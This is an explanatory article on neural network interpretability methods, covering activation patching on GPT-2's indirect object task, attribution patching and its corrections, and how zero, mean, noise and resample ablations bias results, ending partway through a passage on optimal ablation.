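# Causal interventions on neural network activations and counterfactual questions about training

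## Two questions about a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, and training sets those constants from data. Researchers who want to know why a trained network gave a certain answer can run two kinds of experiment. They can leave the trained network as it is and change a number it computes on the way to the answer, or they can change the data or updates used in training and look at the network that results. Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for both, which makes them easy to confuse. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the science of training, distinguishes explaining why a model did something on a given input from explaining why it developed that behaviour at all.

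### Weights, activations and logits

The adjustable constants are the network's weights, and θ stands for all of them together. When the network processes an input, it computes a long series of intermediate numbers, its activations, and then an output. One such run from input to output is a forward pass. In a simple and common design, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, the activations come in layers, and each layer follows from the one before by a rule that Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, writes as

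a⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(W⁽ˡ⁾ a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾).

Here a⁽⁰⁾ is the input, the matrix W⁽ˡ⁾ and the vector b⁽ˡ⁾ hold the weights of layer l, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry separately, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of a⁽ˡ⁾ is a neuron, or unit. Changing the input changes the activations but not the weights.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token's position it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer typically contains an attention block and an MLP, which can sit one after the other or side by side (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*). The attention block consists of several heads, which move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier position and brings a weighted mixture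 of what is there to the current one. The MLP works on one position at a time. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so the vector that reaches a late layer is the sum of all earlier contributions. A researcher can therefore alter one head's contribution without changing the terms already in the sum, although later layers will then compute something different.

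After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A sampling procedure then picks the next token, which is the only step that involves chance.

### How training sets the weights

Training usually starts from random weights and repeats one step many times. The procedure takes a small batch of examples, runs the network on them, and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then finds the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. In the form that Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) give in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic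 Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, with symbols adapted, the update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/b) Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ; θₜ),

where z₁ to z_b are the examples in the batch and η sets the size of the step. The gradient for an example depends on the weights at the moment of the update, and earlier examples have already moved those weights. So no separate portion of the final weights belongs to any one example, and subtracting an example's own updates at the end does not in general give the network that training without it would have produced.

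A training run also involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the batches, and a number called the seed fixes them. Two runs on the same data with different seeds end with somewhat different weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through a run. Someone who has the checkpoints, the batches and the settings can recompute any step of the run, apart from small rounding differences between hardware.

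### The two queries

Write Y(x; θ) for whatever output a researcher chooses to measure on input x with weights θ, for example the logit of a particular token. An activation intervention measures

Y(x; do(h = h′), θ).

The do(·) notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. In transformers, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains, do(h = h′) replaces the function that normally computes h with a constant function that returns h′. The new value h′ might be zero, or the value h has on another input. Earlier activations keep their values, the network recomputes the later ones, and the weights θ stay fixed. Mueller and colleagues, following the causal literature, call the resulting change in the output the indirect effect of h.

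A training counterfactual is a different quantity:

Y(x; θ(D′)).

Researchers have the network θ(D), which was trained on the data D. If the same training procedure were run on an altered version of the data, D′, it would return θ(D′). The whole set of weights would be different, so every activation may be different too, although nothing inside the forward pass is overridden.

A researcher has to settle two things before this second question has a definite answer. The first is how to handle the seed, since θ(D′) is strictly a distribution over possible weights; the researcher can reuse the original seed or average over many. The second is which D′ matches the question. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset of shapes from which two circles and a star are removed. The retrained model still classifies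 circles correctly, because plenty of other circles remain, but it misclassifies the removed star. That experiment measures what those three examples contributed. To learn what the network would be like had it never seen a circle, one has to remove all the circles.

Editing the weights by hand differs from both intervening on activations and changing the training. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, write such an edit as do(θ = θ′) and list it alongside interventions on activations. The edit shows how the network behaves with weights θ′. It is evidence about the effect of a change in training only if there is reason to think that change would have led to θ′.

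The two main queries share many methods. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare methods that credit an output to training examples with methods that credit it to internal components. They argue that the two families differ mainly in perspective, because both rely on perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. That seems right about the techniques, since deleting an example and retraining has much the same design as deleting a neuron and rerunning. But answering one query doesn't necessarily answer the other, and very small models are enough to show this.

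### One network, two histories

The model y = wx has a single weight, w. Fitting it by least squares means choosing the w that minimizes the sum of squared errors. If the training points (x, y) are (1, 2) and (1, 4), the best w is the average of the two targets, which is 3. If the points are instead (1, 3) and (1, 3), the best w is also 3.

The two trained models are identical, so every activation intervention gives the same result in both. If a researcher overwrites the product wx with 10, both output 10. If the researcher feeds in x = 2, both output 6. But if we drop the second training point and refit, the first model's weight w becomes 2, while the second's stays at 3. The second point's contribution depends on the remaining point and the fitting procedure, neither of which is part of the trained model.

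Thudi and colleagues found something similar in standard neural networks, so the result isn't specific to models with one weight. An update depends only on the average gradient of a batch, so they searched for other batches that excluded a given example but had nearly the same average gradient. Replacing batches in this way gives an alternative training history that leads to almost the same weights without the example. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) makes the general point that different datasets can produce the same parameters and the same dataset can produce different ones. Training counterfactuals are still meaningful, since θ(D′) is well defined for a stated dataset and procedure, but the weights alone are not enough to work it out.

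The converse also holds. Suppose a network has two units, h₁ = ux and h₂ = vx, and outputs their sum, y = (u + v)x. We train it by gradient descent on (1, 2) and (1, 4). The error depends only on u + v, so each update changes u and v by the same amount, and u − v keeps its initial value. Two networks with different initial weights then behave as follows.

| | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
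| Initial (u, v) | (1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) |
| Trained (u, v) | (3, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Output at x = 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Output at x = 1 with h₁ set to zero | 0 | 1.5 |
| (u, v) after retraining without (1, 4) | (2.5, −0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Output at x = 1 after that retraining | 2 | 2 |

Both networks compute y = 3x after training, and both would compute y = 2x if trained without the point (1, 4). Varying the data and watching only the outputs would never reveal a difference between them. But A computes the whole function with one unit and B splits it between two, so ablating h₁ (here, setting it to zero) reduces A's output to zero and only halves B's. The data determine the sum of the weights, but how that sum is split between the units depends on the initial weights.

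One can also combine the queries by measuring Y(x; do(h = h′), θ(D′)). Setting h₁ to zero in the retrained networks makes A output −0.5 and B output 1, which neither experiment alone would have revealed.

### Pearl's three rungs

Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, often pictured as the rungs of a ladder. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, match them to seeing, doing and imagining. Questions about association, the first rung, include what we can learn about a disease from a symptom. Questions about intervention, the second, include whether taking aspirin will cure a headache. Counterfactual questions, the third, are about something that has already happened, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache.

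Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to a language model that refuses harmful requests. Let h be the model's internal representation at some layer and y its behaviour, either refusal or compliance.

- **Association.** Does h help to predict y, so that p(y | h) ≠ p(y)? If it does, an outside observer can read off from this layer whether the model will refuse. It doesn't follow that the layer computes the refusal, or that later layers make any use of the information.
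- **Intervention.** Does p(y | do(h = h′)) differ from p(y)? A positive result shows that changing this layer changes how often the model refuses under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).
- **Counterfactual.** On one particular prompt x₀ a jailbreak worked and the model complied. What change to h would have made it refuse on that occasion? An answer applies to that forward pass, and extending it to other prompts takes further argument.

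In most sciences the step from the second rung to the third is hard. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one rung almost always leave questions on the next rung undetermined. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives the practical reason, which is that nobody can rerun a drug trial on the treated patients to see how they would have fared without the drug. The trial measures an average effect, which could be zero even if the drug helps half of the patients and harms the other half.

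### Rerunning a forward pass

A neural network is an exception, because a researcher can rerun it on the same input. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines a counterfactual by three steps. Abduction infers the background conditions from what happened, action makes the hypothetical change, and prediction computes the consequences with those conditions held fixed. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) gives a numerical example. Suppose that Z = X + Y + U, where U is an unseen background term, and that we observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. Then U must be −1, so if Y had been 3, Z would have been 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. The answer is exact because the observation determines U.

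Abduction is trivial for a forward pass up to the logits because the researcher already knows the input. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a network as a causal model whose only outside variable is the input, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention determine every later activation and the output. Rerunning the network on the same input with h set to h′ is therefore an intervention that also shows exactly what this forward pass would have produced had h been h′.

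Joshi and colleagues take a stricter view. They consider a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have answered if its layer-5 activations had been those from "The Colosseum is in". They hold that activation patching, the standard way to copy activations from one run into another, carries out only the action step and lacks the structural model that abduction and prediction require. This seems too strict for raw activations, because the network's own code and weights are the structural model and there is no further hidden state to infer. Bareinboim and colleagues note in passing that anyone who has the mechanisms can compute any causal quantity by simulating them. They expect this to be possible in parts of physics or molecular biology, and it is also possible for a researcher who has the network's weights.

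The same reasoning applies to training. If we treat the data and the seed as the outside variables and the weights as computed from them, then retraining on D′ with the original seed answers a counterfactual question about that particular run. This takes a whole training run instead of a forward pass.

Generated text needs more care because sampling adds randomness after the model computes the logits. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) separate this randomness from the model's computation. They draw a random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, add it to the token's logit, and pick the token with the highest total, which gives exactly the softmax probabilities. Suppose "yes" has logit 2.0 and "no" has 1.0, and the draws are 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so the model outputs "yes". An intervention then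 changes the logits to 1.5 and 1.2. With fresh draws, "yes" would still win more often than not, but with the original draws the totals are 1.8 and 2.1, so the model would have output "no". If the draws were recorded, one can replay them, as *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does with altered prompts. Otherwise, Ravfogel and colleagues infer a range of draws that fit the observed text. The answer then depends on assuming this form of sampling, since other samplers with the same probabilities can imply different counterfactuals.

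### Questions about concepts

People often want to ask about a human-level concept rather than an activation, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. No variable in the network's equations is called "recognised as harmful", so to pose the question, a researcher has to propose a second, simpler causal model whose variables are human-level concepts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) treats such a hypothesised algorithm as a deterministic causal model with its own inner variables.

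The researcher must then connect the two models. Asiaee lists what this takes: a map τ from the network's activations to the values of the high-level variables, and a map ω from each intervention on a high-level variable to an intervention inside the network. The high-level model is a good account to the extent that intervening in the network and then translating gives the same result as intervening in the high-level model directly:

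τ(State(network, x, ω(i))) ≈ State(high-level model, x, i).

Rerunning the network can test a proposed pair of maps, but it doesn't supply them, and different choices can give different answers. In network B above, let the concept be "the predicted value", with τ(h₁, h₂) = h₁ + h₂, and ask what would have happened at x = 1 had the predicted value been 2 instead of 3. Setting the units to (1, 1), (2, 0) or (0.5, 1.5) makes the concept equal to 2. If the output depends only on the sum, all three settings give the same output. If we add a unit that takes its input from h₁ alone, they give three different results. Each result is an exact counterfactual about activations, but which of them, if any, is the counterfactual about the predicted value depends on ω. A claim about "recognising harm" in a large model allows far more choices of ω than this two-unit example.

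## How activation patching works

In activation patching, the new value h′ comes from the same network's run on a different input. The network therefore computes h′ in at least one ordinary run, and the experiment is always about the difference between two particular inputs.

The method goes by several names. In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to study gender bias in language models, with prompts that differed in a pronoun. Atticus Geiger and colleagues used "interchange interventions" in 2020 and 2021 to test whether a network follows a hypothesised algorithm. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced "causal tracing" to look for where a model recalls facts. It corrupts the input with random noise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) treats all of these as variants of one technique.

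### The indirect object task

The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI, in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated 100,000 such prompts from 15 templates. The model's logit for the correct name exceeded its logit for the repeated name by 3.56 on average, and was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

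A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads that roughly follow this procedure. Duplicate Token heads act at the second "John", attend back to the first one, and write information about its position. S-Inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it makes the Name Mover heads attend less to "John". The Name Movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two Negative Name Movers lower the logit of the name they attend to.

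### The procedure

Suppose that we don't know any of this yet and want to find out which heads matter. The logit differences below are illustrative.

1. Choose a clean prompt and a corrupted one. The clean prompt is the sentence above. The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". Both have the same number of tokens, so each position in one corresponds to a position in the other.
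2. Run the model on the clean prompt and cache (save) the activations. The logit difference, Mary minus John, is 3.5.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt. The logit difference, still Mary minus John, is −3.5.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with its cached clean value and let the later layers compute as usual. The logit difference is now −1.4.
5. Repeat step 4 for every other head.

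To make results comparable across prompts, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change by the whole gap between the two unpatched runs:

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

Here the score is (−1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.3, so restoring this one head recovers 30% of the gap. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. Scores can fall outside this range, and the scores of different heads need not add up to 1. Zhang and Nanda average over 500 prompts and count a head as detected if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

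The researcher also chooses how large a piece to patch. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then moving to single heads or neurons once that has narrowed the search. In an ordinary patch, every later component can respond to the new value, so a large effect doesn't show that the patched head affects the output directly. Wang and colleagues therefore found the Name Movers with path patching, which passes the new value only to a chosen target, such as the final logits, and holds the other heads at their original outputs.

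The procedure isn't specific to text. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) apply it to a transformer that classifies sounds from images of their frequencies. While the model processed a recording of rain, they replaced the first MLP's activation with the one from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The vacuum cleaner logit rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the model's classification changed.

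### Denoising and noising

The steps above describe denoising, which puts clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether a component's clean activation is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the clean activation is *necessary* to preserve the behaviour.

The two tests give consistent results for the S-Inhibition heads on this pair of prompts. Zhang and Nanda restored all of these heads in the corrupted run and measured a recovery of 1.04. Wang and colleagues instead inserted the heads' corrupted outputs into the clean run, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, nearly a complete reversal.

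Whether a component is "sufficient" or "necessary" depends on how the two prompts differ. The S-Inhibition heads could not produce "Mary" alone. They are sufficient in a run where the rest of the model already processes the text as English and predicts a name, as it does on both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that identify the leader, but it will miss any component that represents only that the answer should be a country.

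A denoising patch also brings in the effects of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one later neuron, which combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean value already includes the head's contribution. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding (the vector that represents the word at the input) breaks the answer. So denoising a cross-section of the circuit can be enough to restore the answer, but the answer survives noising only if the whole circuit stays clean.

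Each direction can also miss relevant components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with logic gates. In their example, components A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and a third component, C, combines them and determines the output.

| Run | A, B | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise A only | 1, 0 | 0 (no effect) | 1 (restored) |
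| Noise A only | 0, 1 | 0 (broken) | 1 (no effect) |

The same holds for B. If C is an AND gate, denoising one component at a time misses both A and B, since restoring either leaves the other at its corrupted value. If C is an OR gate, noising one at a time misses both, since the unpatched one keeps the output at 1. Patching A and B together would reveal them in either case, but a model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs, and larger groups are far more numerous. AND-like structure can arise when one head depends on an earlier one, and OR-like structure when heads perform the same function, as the backup heads in the IOI circuit do. A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no role.

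### The prompt pair sets the question

Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes both which name occurs twice and whether the repeated name was mentioned first or second. Wang and colleagues separated these two changes by building several variants of each prompt, caching the S-Inhibition heads' outputs on them, and inserting those outputs into the original run.

| Names in the source prompt | Repeated name | Place of its first mention | Logit difference after patching |
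| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary, John … John | original | original | 3.55 |
| Alice, Bob … Bob | unrelated | original | 2.45 |
| John, Mary … Mary | swapped | original | 1.77 |
| John, Mary … John | original | swapped | −0.99 |
| Bob, Alice … Bob | unrelated | swapped | −1.96 |
| Mary, John … Mary | swapped | swapped | −3.16 |

The heads evidently carry both kinds of information, and position matters more. Let P be 1 if the position is the original one and −1 if it is swapped, and let T be 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or swapped name. Then 2.31P + 0.99T predicts the logit difference with an average error of 7% of the baseline. Someone who tried only the last row would have seen a large effect without knowing which kind of information caused it.

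The choice of prompt pair also affects which heads patching detects. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", they detected three of the four S-Inhibition heads but only one of the three Name Movers. When they instead kept the second "John" and replaced the two names in the opening clause with random ones, most of the metrics they tried detected all three Name Movers, and none detected an S-Inhibition head. This makes sense because "Mary" no longer appears in the corrupted prompt, so the patch has to supply the name.

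A third option is to remove the repetition, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues took their replacement values from prompts like this. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) compared them with pairs that only swap the names, looking at the circuit's four induction heads, which help detect that a name has occurred before. Noising ranks all four heads outside the top 26 with swapped names, but ranks one of them second with three different names. A prompt with swapped names still repeats a name, so patching from it does little to disturb a component that detects repetition.

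In the same paper, Vaidvanathan and colleagues qualify the older advice on noising and denoising by proving that the two directions estimate different causal quantities, which differ by an interaction between the component and the rest of the network. When they ranked all of GPT-2 small's heads both ways, the rank correlation (1 means identical order) was 0.919 for pairs that swap the names and 0.509 for pairs that remove the repetition. In GPT-2 medium, the second figure dropped to 0.15. The choice of direction therefore hardly matters for close pairs but can change the conclusion for distant ones.

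Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for exploration, because they isolate one property at a time. To confirm a finished hypothesis, they recommend varied prompts that change everything the circuit is supposed to handle. In both cases, the result applies to the kind of prompt tested, and the same attention heads may do something else on other text.

### Metrics and corruption methods

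Researchers have measured the effect of a patch in several ways, which can disagree. For IOI, they usually use the logit difference. It doesn't change when a component raises the logits of all names equally, and it is close to linear in what each component adds to the residual stream. Probability is not linear in these contributions. If only two answers were possible, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 would raise the right answer's probability from 27% to 73%, but raising it from 4 to 6 would add less than two percentage points. Measured by probability, a component that always adds the same amount would therefore look important or trivial depending on what the other components add.

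Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, "Mary" had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The cutoff for detection was about −0.027, so one of the two Negative Name Movers, which scored −0.022, went undetected. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005, and they detected neither head with this metric. Using the logit difference, they detected both heads in each setting.

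The logit difference can make damage to the model look like recovery. If the pair is symmetric, as in the running example, a patch that breaks the model and leaves the two names with equal logits moves the difference from −3.5 to 0, which counts as 50% recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits too.

A third metric, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the whole output distribution P with that of the clean run:

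D(P_clean ‖ P) = Σₜ P_clean(t) · log(P_clean(t) / P(t)),

where t runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it registers helpful and harmful deviations alike. It also registers changes that have nothing to do with the choice between Mary and John.

The method of corrupting the prompt also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda compared replacing key words with similar ones, as in all the examples so far, with adding large Gaussian noise to those words' embeddings, as Meng and colleagues did. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect in the MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, word replacement gave the sharper peak. On a task where GPT-2 small completes a date with a later year, the two methods identified mostly different heads.

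Zhang and Nanda suspected, with some evidence from IOI, that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the Name Movers' attention to the correct name is 0.58. Word replacement preserves this pattern but swaps the two names' roles. Under noise, attention is split between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21, and restoring the S-Inhibition heads recovers only 0.49 of the logit difference, compared with 1.04 under word replacement. Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative, but by 2024 Heimersheim and Nanda reported that researchers had made little recent use of noise corruption, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the typical experiment as noising with a matched prompt. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising, so their rankings of metrics and heads may not carry over exactly to noising.

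### Attribution patching

Exact patching takes a separate forward pass for every component on every prompt pair, so the number of passes grows as n × k for n pairs and k components, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes. This is manageable for 144 heads. But Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and patching each one would take as many forward passes.

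Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects at once. Let M(h) be the metric as a function of one component's activation h, with everything else running on the clean prompt. Noising measures M(h′) − M(h), where h′ is the corrupted activation. A Taylor expansion around h gives

M(h′) − M(h) = (h′ − h) · ∇M(h) + ½ (h′ − h)ᵀ H (h′ − h) + …,

where ∇M(h) is the gradient, which gives the metric's rate of change along each entry of h, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

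estimated effect = (h′ − h) · ∇M(h).

For every component, two forward passes give h and h′, and one backward pass, the same computation used to get gradients in training, gives ∇M(h). These three passes replace billions, and the estimate is exact if the metric changes linearly between h and h′.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the metric's gradient by the change in activation, and this estimate is often inaccurate. Suppose a head divides its attention between "Mary" and "John", so that the share on "Mary" is a(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the difference between their scores, and suppose the metric is 4a(s). In the clean run, s is 6 and the share is 0.998. In the corrupted run, s is −1 and the share is 0.269. Exact patching would lower the metric by 2.91. But the attention is saturated at s = 6, so the metric's gradient there is only about 0.01. Multiplying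 it by the change of −7 gives an estimated drop of 0.07, which is too small by a factor of about 40. In experiments on Pythia-12B, an open language model, Kramár and colleagues found that many of the components that attribution patching wrongly ranked low were queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention scores.

The improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention shares exactly and uses the linear approximation only for the computation that follows. In the example above, this gives 4 × (0.269 − 0.998), or about −2.9, which is correct. Making this correction for all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two extra forward passes.

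AtP* also addresses cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. For example, a component might change the metric by 5.0 directly and by −4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the approximation overstates the second part by a ninth, the estimate is zero and the component is wrongly ranked as unimportant. To reduce such errors, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. Near-cancellations tend to depend on the particular prompt pair, so this helps less when the estimates are already averaged over many pairs.

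They use the estimates to decide which components to patch exactly, starting with the highest. Exact patching rules out components whose effects were overestimated, but it misses any that the approximation ranked too low to be checked. To limit that risk, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate a statistical upper bound on the largest effect they could have missed.

Later methods mostly change the gradient. EAP-IG, which scores connections between components, averages the gradient over several inputs on a straight line between the corrupted and clean embeddings. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that this counters the flat-region problem because some of those points lie where the curve is steep. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing the output's value back through the network while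 keeping the total the same at each layer. It needs only one backward pass, and its estimates follow exact patching more closely than those of ordinary attribution patching.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes. It also describes Guided-AP, which measures a few components exactly, learns the pattern of errors, and adjusts the other estimates. A second-order Taylor term computed at the clean point can still leave a large error. In the saturated example, it raises the estimated drop from 0.07 to about 0.31, but the true drop is 2.91. For a change that large, one has to evaluate the network somewhere other than the clean run, by averaging along a path, recomputing the attention, or doing the patch itself.

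## What replaces the original activation

Activation patching needs a second prompt that matches the first. When one is hard to construct, as it is for many behaviours, researchers usually ablate the component instead. They overwrite its activation with a value that holds little or no information about the input, and measure how much the output changes. But an ordinary trained network has no built-in value for "absent". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that there is no reason to expect zero, the seemingly obvious choice, to be a neutral state for a component.

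A toy model shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose the logit difference is

LD = (P − 10) + Q + (|R| − 2),

where P, Q and R are the activations of three units. P is 10 on every prompt. Q is 2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the others, and its sign determines the right answer. R is also 2 or −2, independently of Q, but only its size affects the output. On ordinary prompts the terms with P and R are therefore zero, and LD = Q. The table gives the average squared change in LD when we intervene on one unit.

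| Replacement | P | Q | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean over prompts | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Original plus Gaussian noise (standard deviation 3) | 9 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Value from a random prompt | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Best constant | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Only Q carries information that affects the answer, but zero ablation makes P look 25 times as important as Q. Mean ablation gives P a score of zero.

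### Zero and the mean

We can write any activation as its average plus a deviation that depends on the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split to explain that zero ablation and mean ablation disagree because zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Zeroing a component therefore tests what happens if it contributes nothing, which is what someone who wants to delete it needs to know. Mean ablation tests whether the network uses the component's variation between inputs.

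*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) describes a real counterpart to unit P. A vision transformer represents an image as a sequence of tokens, one for each patch, and some models, including DINOv3, add a few "register" tokens that correspond to no patch. A simple classifier trained on DINOv3's output identified the object in 62.0% of images. Setting the registers' activations to zero after every layer reduced accuracy to 25.4%. Replacing them with the average register activations instead gave 62.1%. Random noise with the same mean and variance gave 62.0%, as did registers from other images.

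The classifier therefore depends on the registers holding plausible values, but not on what they encode about the particular image. Mean ablation isn't always harmless, though. Applying it to the token that summarises the whole image reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes.

Replacing a component's activation with zero should have about the same effect as replacing it with its average when that average is close to zero, and it often does. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost under each method on tests of grammar. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five language models whose average activations are close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero. This matters because much of the work on circuits uses GPT-2. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language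 Models* (2026) reports that disabling five attention heads in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, lowered its score on mathematical word problems by 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with means, a difference within the variation between samples.

Mean ablation can insert a value that the component never takes. The average of R, for example, is 0, which R never equals, so inserting it changes the output even though the sign of R is irrelevant. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) shows that the mean is the best constant under squared error if the later computation is linear in the component, but can be arbitrarily bad otherwise. A mean can also leak information. Indirect-object prompts vary in length, so at the last position of the longest prompt, the average may be that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling the late positions.

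Neither method changes the activation by a consistent amount, as Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make clear with a scale for pairs of prompts that have opposite answers. If a neuron has activation a on one prompt and a′ on its partner, they assign the replacement value v a dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), with m = (a + a′) / 2.

The dose is 1 at the neuron's value on the original prompt, −1 at its value on the paired prompt, and 0 halfway between, where the neuron no longer distinguishes the two answers. If those values are 5 and 3, zero ablation has a dose of −4, which pushes the neuron far past its value for the opposite answer. Mean ablation has a dose of 0 for this pair if the dataset mean is 4, but a dose of −5 for a pair with values 4.6 and 4.4. A fixed replacement tends to overshoot further when the contrast between the two prompts is smaller.

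### Noise and values from other inputs

Adding Gaussian noise to an activation tests how much the output changes when the signal is degraded. The result depends on the amount of noise. In the toy model, P and Q get the same score because each passes on all the noise, although only one of them carries information. Noise also leaves some of the original signal in place, so Li and Janson call it a partial ablation.

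In language models, noise can reverse the apparent role of a component. Zhang and Nanda found that, by most of their metrics, noise made one Duplicate Token head in GPT-2 small seem to harm performance on the indirect object task, although other evidence shows that the head helps. They suspect that noise in the word embeddings most disrupts early heads like this one.

Li and Janson tested whether noise also blurs where an effect is located. They ran causal tracing on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, either adding noise to the subject's embeddings or replacing them with a trained constant. Restoring five attention layers at the final token recovered up to 42.6% of the right answer's lost probability with the constant and up to 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, which seem to matter little, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Compared with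 the constant, noise therefore lowered the measured effects of the most influential layers and raised those of the rest.

Resample ablation replaces a component's value with the value it has on a randomly chosen prompt. This tests whether the output depends on the component having its value for the current input, and the replacement is a value the component produces on some input. But the replacement also brings in information about the other prompt. For Q, half of the resampled values match the original and the other half push the output towards the wrong answer, so its score is 8 rather than 4.

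Replacing a component's activation can have two effects, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing adds false information, which can make the network process the input as if it were a different one, or create a conflict between components that never occurred in training. Taking the replacement from a closely matched prompt reduces such conflicts because most of the information it carries is still true of the original input. For the same reason, it doesn't remove everything the component encodes.

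### The constant that does least harm

Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, tries to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. It replaces the activation h with the constant

a* = argminₐ Eₓ[D(P(x) ‖ P(x; do(h = a)))],

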